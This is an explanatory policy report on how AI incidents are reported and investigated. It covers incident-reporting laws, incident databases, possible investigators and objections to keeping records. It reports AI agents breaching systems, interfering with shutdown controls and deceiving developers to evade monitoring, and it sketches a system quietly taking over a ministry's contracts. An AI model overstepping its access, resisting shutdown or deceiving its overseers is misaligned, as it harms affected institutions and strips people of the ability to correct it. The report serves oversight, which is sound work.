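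The agencies wrote their voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although NSA (2026) encourages everyone who uses such systems to adopt the practices. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that victims remain dangerously exposed. An Australian case supports that complaint, since it involved a delay in notification that voluntary guidance can't prevent. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, Australia's prime minister said the company didn't notify him until 10 September, when it emailed a general government inbox.

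### Which reports does the law require?

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that oblige developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force |
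| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Most of these duties depend on harm. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether it qualifies depends largely on how one reads the condition about risk. The forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* warns that different reporting rules leave gaps between jurisdictions. From January, a report on the same incident could be due within three days in New York and within fifteen in California.

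None of the three laws would require the ministry to report that its officials had stopped reading bids. The EU Act also has logging rules for certain high-risk uses, but scoring public contracts isn't one of them. Even for those uses, logs must be kept for only six months, so they could cover only part of the three years over which Firm A's share of road contracts grew.

Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a developer about to release a model would first make a written case that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. The government could then demand information and order all relevant developers to strengthen their security.

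Lawmakers could adapt this idea to institutions. The ministry might have to claim that it could score its 100 largest contracts by hand within a month, which takes ten trained evaluators (200 days of work ÷ 20 working days in a month). If a resignation left it with nine, it would have to report that it had lost this ability, even if no contract had gone wrong. This would create a reportable event for the delegation route, which otherwise has none.

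### What incident databases can add

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. Public databases support this continuous exchange. Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted files, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

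According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents, while the Loss of Control Observatory found hundreds on X. The totals differ so much because the databases use different sources and different rules for what to include. They also don't record how many agents were running without incident, so investigators can't get the prior probability they need from them. Bollinger and colleagues rate the databases as easy to use but only moderately valuable for detection. An investigator can search them for similar behaviour by the same model, but they are unlikely to include a case such as a ministry slowly losing its evaluators.

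### Comparing the possible investigators

Developers have the transcripts, training data and ability to run the model again, so they are best placed to explain its behaviour. They also have the strongest reasons to limit what outsiders learn. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. As The Decoder describes the proposal, these researchers would ask whether copies of the model had colluded, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

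METR and Redwood Research had much less access than this after the Hugging Face attack. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts. Critics cited by Johnson ask why AI companies use small non-profits rather than established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to reconstruct a break-in, but answering questions about training takes different expertise, so a serious case probably needs both. METR might get some of the work it proposes, although that doesn't make the list of questions wrong.

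Institutions that use AI know which decisions matter and what officials did before AI. But a ministry may not want to discover that it has lost control, and it can't inspect its supplier's model. A national audit office that reports to parliament would be a better choice because it is used to examining reluctant ministries. The ministry's contract with the supplier could give the audit office the right to see logs and to have old model versions preserved.

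**Government institutes** have technical staff and sometimes test models before release, but some depend on companies' cooperation for access, as the UK AI Security Institute does. An institute may also hesitate to accuse its own government. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a separate US body with power to subpoena witnesses, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, with at most three from one party. The board would examine near misses as well as attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. It wouldn't assign legal fault, which should make witnesses more candid. However, a system that had quietly taken over a ministry's contracts would probably be outside its remit. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026,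 *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December indicated that current legislation may already allow adequate enforcement without new laws. California's attorney general used existing powers to subpoena OpenAI in September. But a prosecutor looks for a breach of the law, and a ministry can legally hand over its decisions to AI systems.

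**Independent monitors** can examine institutions and companies that would never invite them. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor with a federated structure, so that no single country controls it. It would work mainly from open sources. National AI safety institutes would connect it to confidential data, and cloud and model providers would agree to share some of theirs. Philanthropists could fund its launch now. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The monitor would therefore be more useful for raising suspicions that governments ignore than for confirming them or ruling them out.

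The audit office seems the best choice to lead an investigation of the ministry, with an institute providing technical help and a monitor repeating a sample of the work with different tools. If the audit office and the minister's staff use the same model as the ministry, at least one of them should handle this finding without that model.

### Objections to keeping and sharing the records

Usage records could become a means of surveillance, because a provider's logs contain private conversations and a government could use them to find critics as easily as to find a rogue agent. The provider could first hand over account names, times and volumes, and release the text only under a court order for a particular account. Even times and volumes reveal something about people, so investigators should have to log their searches for a separate body to review. Officials also need protection from being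 judged on their reading times. Otherwise, an official could leave a bid open during lunch to seem diligent, which would make the record worthless as evidence.

The monitoring tools would also interest attackers, who could use a list of every agent's permissions to choose which one to hijack. Splitting the records between several holders reduces this danger, though it slows an urgent investigation. A leaked list of test files would spoil the tests. To guard against this, investigators can publish their general methods and keep the test files secret.

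Companies have legitimate trade secrets, including model weights and training methods. Investigators can examine these on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. A judge or another outsider should decide what to remove from the published version, because a company that decides for itself can withhold embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret.

Cost is a stronger objection for a small town council than for a ministry. Storing logs is fairly cheap, but reading them and maintaining evaluators' skills is not. A council could limit the full decision log to its largest contracts and share evaluators with neighbouring councils.

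Even when reports are compulsory, a company might describe an incident accurately but search only the logs from the week that makes it look best, or exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers. Regulators could require the company to state which logs it searched, for which dates and by what method, and to let an outsider draw a random sample from the logs it did not search. A similar check exposed gaps in the transcripts that OpenAI first supplied after the Hugging Face attack.
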